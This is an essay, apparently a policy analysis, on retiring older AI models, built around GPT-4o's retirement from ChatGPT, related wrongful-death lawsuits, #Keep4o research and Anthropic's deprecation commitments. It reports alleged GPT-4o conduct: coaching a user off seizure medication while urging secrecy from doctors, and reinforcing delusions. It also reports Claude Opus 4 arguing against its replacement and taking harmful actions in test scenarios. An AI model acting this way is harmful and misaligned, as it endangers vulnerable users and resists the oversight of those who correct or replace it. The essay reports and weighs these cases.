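A provider could keep older models available and let each user decide whether to switch. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o for about six months, but only for paying users, and then withdrew the model although some of them still preferred it.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

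Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and GPT-4o returned as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more style settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

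The 0.1% figure is low partly because free users couldn't choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even 0.1% is a lot of people in a product this size, at 100,000 for every 100 million daily users.

Businesses and schools kept access to GPT-4o for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. The retirement covered only text. ChatGPT's voice and image features ran on separate models with a similar base, and OpenAI kept those models.

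GPT-4o will remain available in the API for almost a year longer. OpenAI says on its deprecations page that it will shut down the last two snapshots on 14 January 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice instead of its usual minimum of six, and doesn't explain why the notice was shorter.

Those two snapshots date from August and November 2024, so they predate the version that ChatGPT subscribers campaigned to keep. The alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` had followed the ChatGPT version more closely, but OpenAI shut it down on 17 February 2026. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. Developers therefore had no way to preserve it for their users.

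### The argument for choice

People who wanted GPT-4o back could argue as follows:

(1) Users know what they are choosing.

(2) They are the best judges of their own interests.

(3) If the choice turns out badly, the harm falls on them.

So a provider that offers both models can leave the decision to its users.

The argument for letting users keep older models is strong for some people. A security researcher who keeps an older model because newer ones refuse legitimate work has probably tested both and can check the answers. The argument doesn't apply to free users who were never offered the older model, or to customers of a third-party product that chooses the model for them.

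### What users know when they choose

OpenAI tends to describe the choice between models in terms of speed, depth and style. When it added a setting for how long a model thinks, it described the options as offering lighter, faster responses or more extended reasoning. Its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement discussed warmth, creativity and unnecessary refusals, but did not compare how safely the old and new models handled a crisis. OpenAI had published such a comparison three months earlier, in a separate post that subscribers choosing a model from the menu had no particular reason to look for.

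The model a user selected was also not always the one that answered. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT's router override the user's choice when a message was sensitive. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch was temporary and applied message by message. Someone who picked GPT-4o because it comforted them might therefore have received another model's answers when they sought that comfort. The switch may still have made them safer.

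As defenders of choice can point out, users learn more about a model's tone and everyday reliability from experience than from a warning. Someone who has used GPT-4o every day for a year knows its habits better than a person who has only read its system card. But even a heavy user may never have seen its rare failures, and users who are enjoying flattery find it hard to recognise.

Another reply is that if users lack information, the provider should give it to them and keep the model available. OpenAI could easily put a sentence about safety beside an old model's name. Premise (1) was doubtful for GPT-4o, but a provider could make it true for most users.

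### Whether users judge their own interests best

The lawsuit most relevant to premise (2) concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule to cut her daily 400 mg of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, to zero over about 25 days and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

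By then, GPT-4o was available in ordinary chats only to subscribers who selected it. If the complaint is right about the model and the dates, Wan had probably chosen it over newer ones. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told reporters that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If that is true, it is a problem for anyone who wants to leave the choice to users, because OpenAI was offering GPT-4o alongside the safer models at the time.

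Her parents sued on 27 October 2026, and their allegations are unproven. Older cases have moved further, but the main rulings reported up to August 2026 concern procedure:

- In February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order by the Superior Court of California (2026) lists cases from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles.
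- In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit because of the overlapping state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- In August, the judge in charge of the coordinated cases appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

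These rulings don't decide whether GPT-4o caused anyone's death. Even if the plaintiffs win, the cases can't show how often users misjudge their interests, because people GPT-4o helped have no reason to sue.

OpenAI's own comparison is more systematic. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated answers from GPT-4o and from the GPT-5 version of October 2025:

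| Type of conversation | Sample size | Reduction in undesired answers with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other serious mental health concerns | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI doesn't give GPT-4o's rates. A fall from 50% to 24% and a fall from 2% to just under 1% would both be 52% reductions. The conversations were deliberately difficult, and the experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. But a gap this large in all three areas is good evidence that GPT-5 was better for people in distress.

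However, the experts did not rate the version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August. That version did far worse than the October one on the automated mental health test, and OpenAI gives no GPT-4o score for that test. The people who protested in August may have been right that the replacement was no better for them. The case against choosing GPT-4o is much stronger from October, when subscribers could switch to the improved model.

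Most users don't show signs of a mental health crisis in their conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose may have judged her own interests well. Adults also choose riskier products than chatbots, and a company that overrules their choice needs a better reason than its own view of what is good for them.

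Premise (2) relies on judgement that a mental health crisis can impair, and the choice of model matters most to people in such a crisis. A person in a manic episode, for example, may feel that only the model that agrees with them understands them.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports some critics' argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This could be true of some campaigners, but people also campaign to keep things that are good for them. If every defence of a model counts as evidence of a problem, no user could give evidence in its favour. Showing that GPT-4o distorted its users' judgement would require more than their wish to keep it, such as evidence that they became more isolated the longer they used it.

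### Whether the harm falls only on the user

Premise (3) is about responsibility. We let adults take many risks because they bear the consequences, but we don't usually extend this to children.

The best-known suit over ChatGPT concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

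Supporters of choice can answer that protecting children justifies age limits but not taking a model away from adults. OpenAI's estimates of which users are under 18 will sometimes be wrong, but a provider could offer older models only to users who have verified their age.

Retiring one model doesn't remove the danger to children either. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death in conversations between January and April 2026, before he died by suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) doesn't name the model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than two months before his death, so he probably had at least some of the conversations with newer models.

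Other suits concern people who had not chosen any model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. The Daily Journal reports that the complaints allege the model reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. Soelberg died two days before GPT-5 launched, so he never had a choice between the two models. Even if he had, his mother could have been in the same danger.

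In another case, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She claims the model let him write convincing documents faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss several of their claims, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

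A newer model might have done the same damage, and it could certainly write false reports just as quickly. The older model would still be worse if it were more likely to confirm a delusion, and OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-4o was. Suspending a dangerous user's account is a more precise remedy than retiring a model that many others use harmlessly, but the company has to identify the user before anyone gets hurt.

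Better information can't make premise (3) true, because people harmed by someone else's chatbot don't get to choose the model. User choice can settle the matter for an adult who uses an old model to write fiction, but not where a model's faults endanger children or bystanders.

### Harm from taking a model away

Removing a model can also hurt people, and most research on this harm relies on what users wrote about their loss. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Two researchers coded every post for ten themes, with high agreement. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks.

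Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief and betrayal did not vary in the same way. This suggests that a gentler transition might reduce anger about the company's conduct more than sadness about the model, although a correlation between words in posts can't establish that.

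Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons.

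Both studies include only people who joined a public campaign, so neither shows what share of GPT-4o's users felt this way. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience, and Wu deliberately makes no inferences about anyone's psychological state.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. This interpretation fits many of the posts, but it doesn't account for the professionals who had built their work around GPT-4o or the people who objected mainly to having no say.

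Research on companion apps found similar reactions. In 2023, the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai describes a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users experienced this as their companion's death and felt betrayed. Banks studied people who lost their companions when another app, Soulmate, shut down. Some described the loss as a deletion, others as a departure or a death, and some tried to recreate the companion on a different service.

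Lai gives no sample sizes for these two studies. As she describes them, they explain how users understood their loss but don't measure how long the distress lasted. Replika and Soulmate users had also chosen companion apps, so they may react more strongly than most ChatGPT users.

Grief over a retired model can be intense without causing lasting harm. To find out whether it causes such harm, researchers would need to measure the same people's wellbeing before the retirement and several months after it, and compare them with similar people who kept the model. OpenAI's schedule allowed a rough version of this comparison, because business and school customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs for seven weeks after everyone else lost it. However, those customers probably used it less for companionship.

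Removal could also send people to less safe services. The GPT-4o snapshots were still available in the API after February 2026, so another company could have offered them in an app that lacked ChatGPT's crisis features and didn't switch sensitive messages to another model. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, including other services and the API, but this may understate how many people moved, because those who left had less reason to keep posting.

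### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI refers struggling users to crisis support. It also tells people affected by a model change that they can adjust the new model's personality and that it trains its models to encourage real-world connection. This advice is useful after a change, but it doesn't let users delay or reverse one.

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to start comparing models as soon as Anthropic announces a retirement, using the kinds of conversation that matter most to them. It also suggests having Claude review their favourite old chats and write instructions for the new model to follow. Anthropic says this can't fully reproduce a particular model, and warns that it has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after release.

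Anthropic had set out its wider policy in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which lists four downsides of retiring a model. Two are that users may lose a model they value and that researchers may lose the chance to study it. The other two concern the model itself.

Retiring an older model carries a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly favoured ethical means, but when the scenario left no other option, it took harmful actions that its developers had not intended. These artificial scenarios don't show that a real retirement would provoke such behaviour. They do raise the possibility that an old model with fixed weights may act differently once its context includes news of its replacement, which premise (B) doesn't account for.

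The last downside, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is to the models' welfare. They might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might affect these. Anthropic treats this possibility as a reason for inexpensive precautions, which seems proportionate when nobody knows whether models have experiences.

Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model put into significant internal use after it made this promise, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement, record any preferences about future models and keep a report. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users. Anthropic responded by publishing its advice page for users.

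The commitments don't include continued access. Anthropic says it can't avoid retiring models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public rise roughly in line with their number. It is exploring ways to bring some back, but gives no date, and it doesn't commit to acting on the preferences it records. Because the weights are preserved, users could regain a retired model, but only if Anthropic decides to offer it. The weights are more useful for safety research, since the company can still run new tests on an old model and find out what later versions got worse at.

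### Options between keeping and removing

A provider can give users longer notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's ChatGPT users half as much notice as it gave GPT-5.6's subscribers in November 2026. Longer notice gives people time to test the replacement and finish projects, but it also prolongs their exposure to the old model's faults. Suppose 100,000 people each have one conversation a day with an old model that fails in two of every 10,000 conversations, while its replacement fails in one. Extending the notice from 15 days to 90 would cause 750 more failures. The provider would also have to keep paying for the old model's servers.

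Warning users about an older model's risks would be less disruptive than retiring it. OpenAI could have written beside GPT-4o's name that clinicians found more undesirable answers about self-harm with this model than with GPT-5. To keep such a notice accurate, a company would have to rerun its safety tests on old models whenever the default changed. It might also fear that plaintiffs would quote the notice in court. Someone in a crisis may ignore the warning, so it works best for people who choose a model when they are not in crisis.

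OpenAI kept the old model available with stronger safeguards by switching sensitive messages to another model. This protects people who would ignore a warning, but many of the switches can be mistaken because sensitive messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would correctly flag 450 in every million messages and wrongly flag about 10,000, so more than 95% of the switches would be unnecessary.

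One unnecessary switch may only change the tone of an answer, but many would spoil the experience that users stayed for. In Wu's study, 8% of the posts were mainly about changes OpenAI made to the model's behaviour through switching, safety mechanisms and other settings. A visible notice at each switch would at least show users which model was answering. For bystanders and children, switching is better than a warning because it doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

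The last option is to give the new model a style similar to the old one's, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This costs less than running an old model indefinitely and may satisfy people who mainly liked how GPT-4o wrote, but it won't satisfy the user in Lai's study who said "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" about a companion of that name.

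A warmer setting that resembles GPT-4o's style could also bring back part of the old risk, because a model that is pleasant to confide in may encourage people to rely on it even if it doesn't flatter or agree with them. Before offering such a setting, a developer should repeat its tests for emotional reliance with the setting switched on. A good score for the standard personality may not apply to the one that GPT-4o's former users are most likely to choose.
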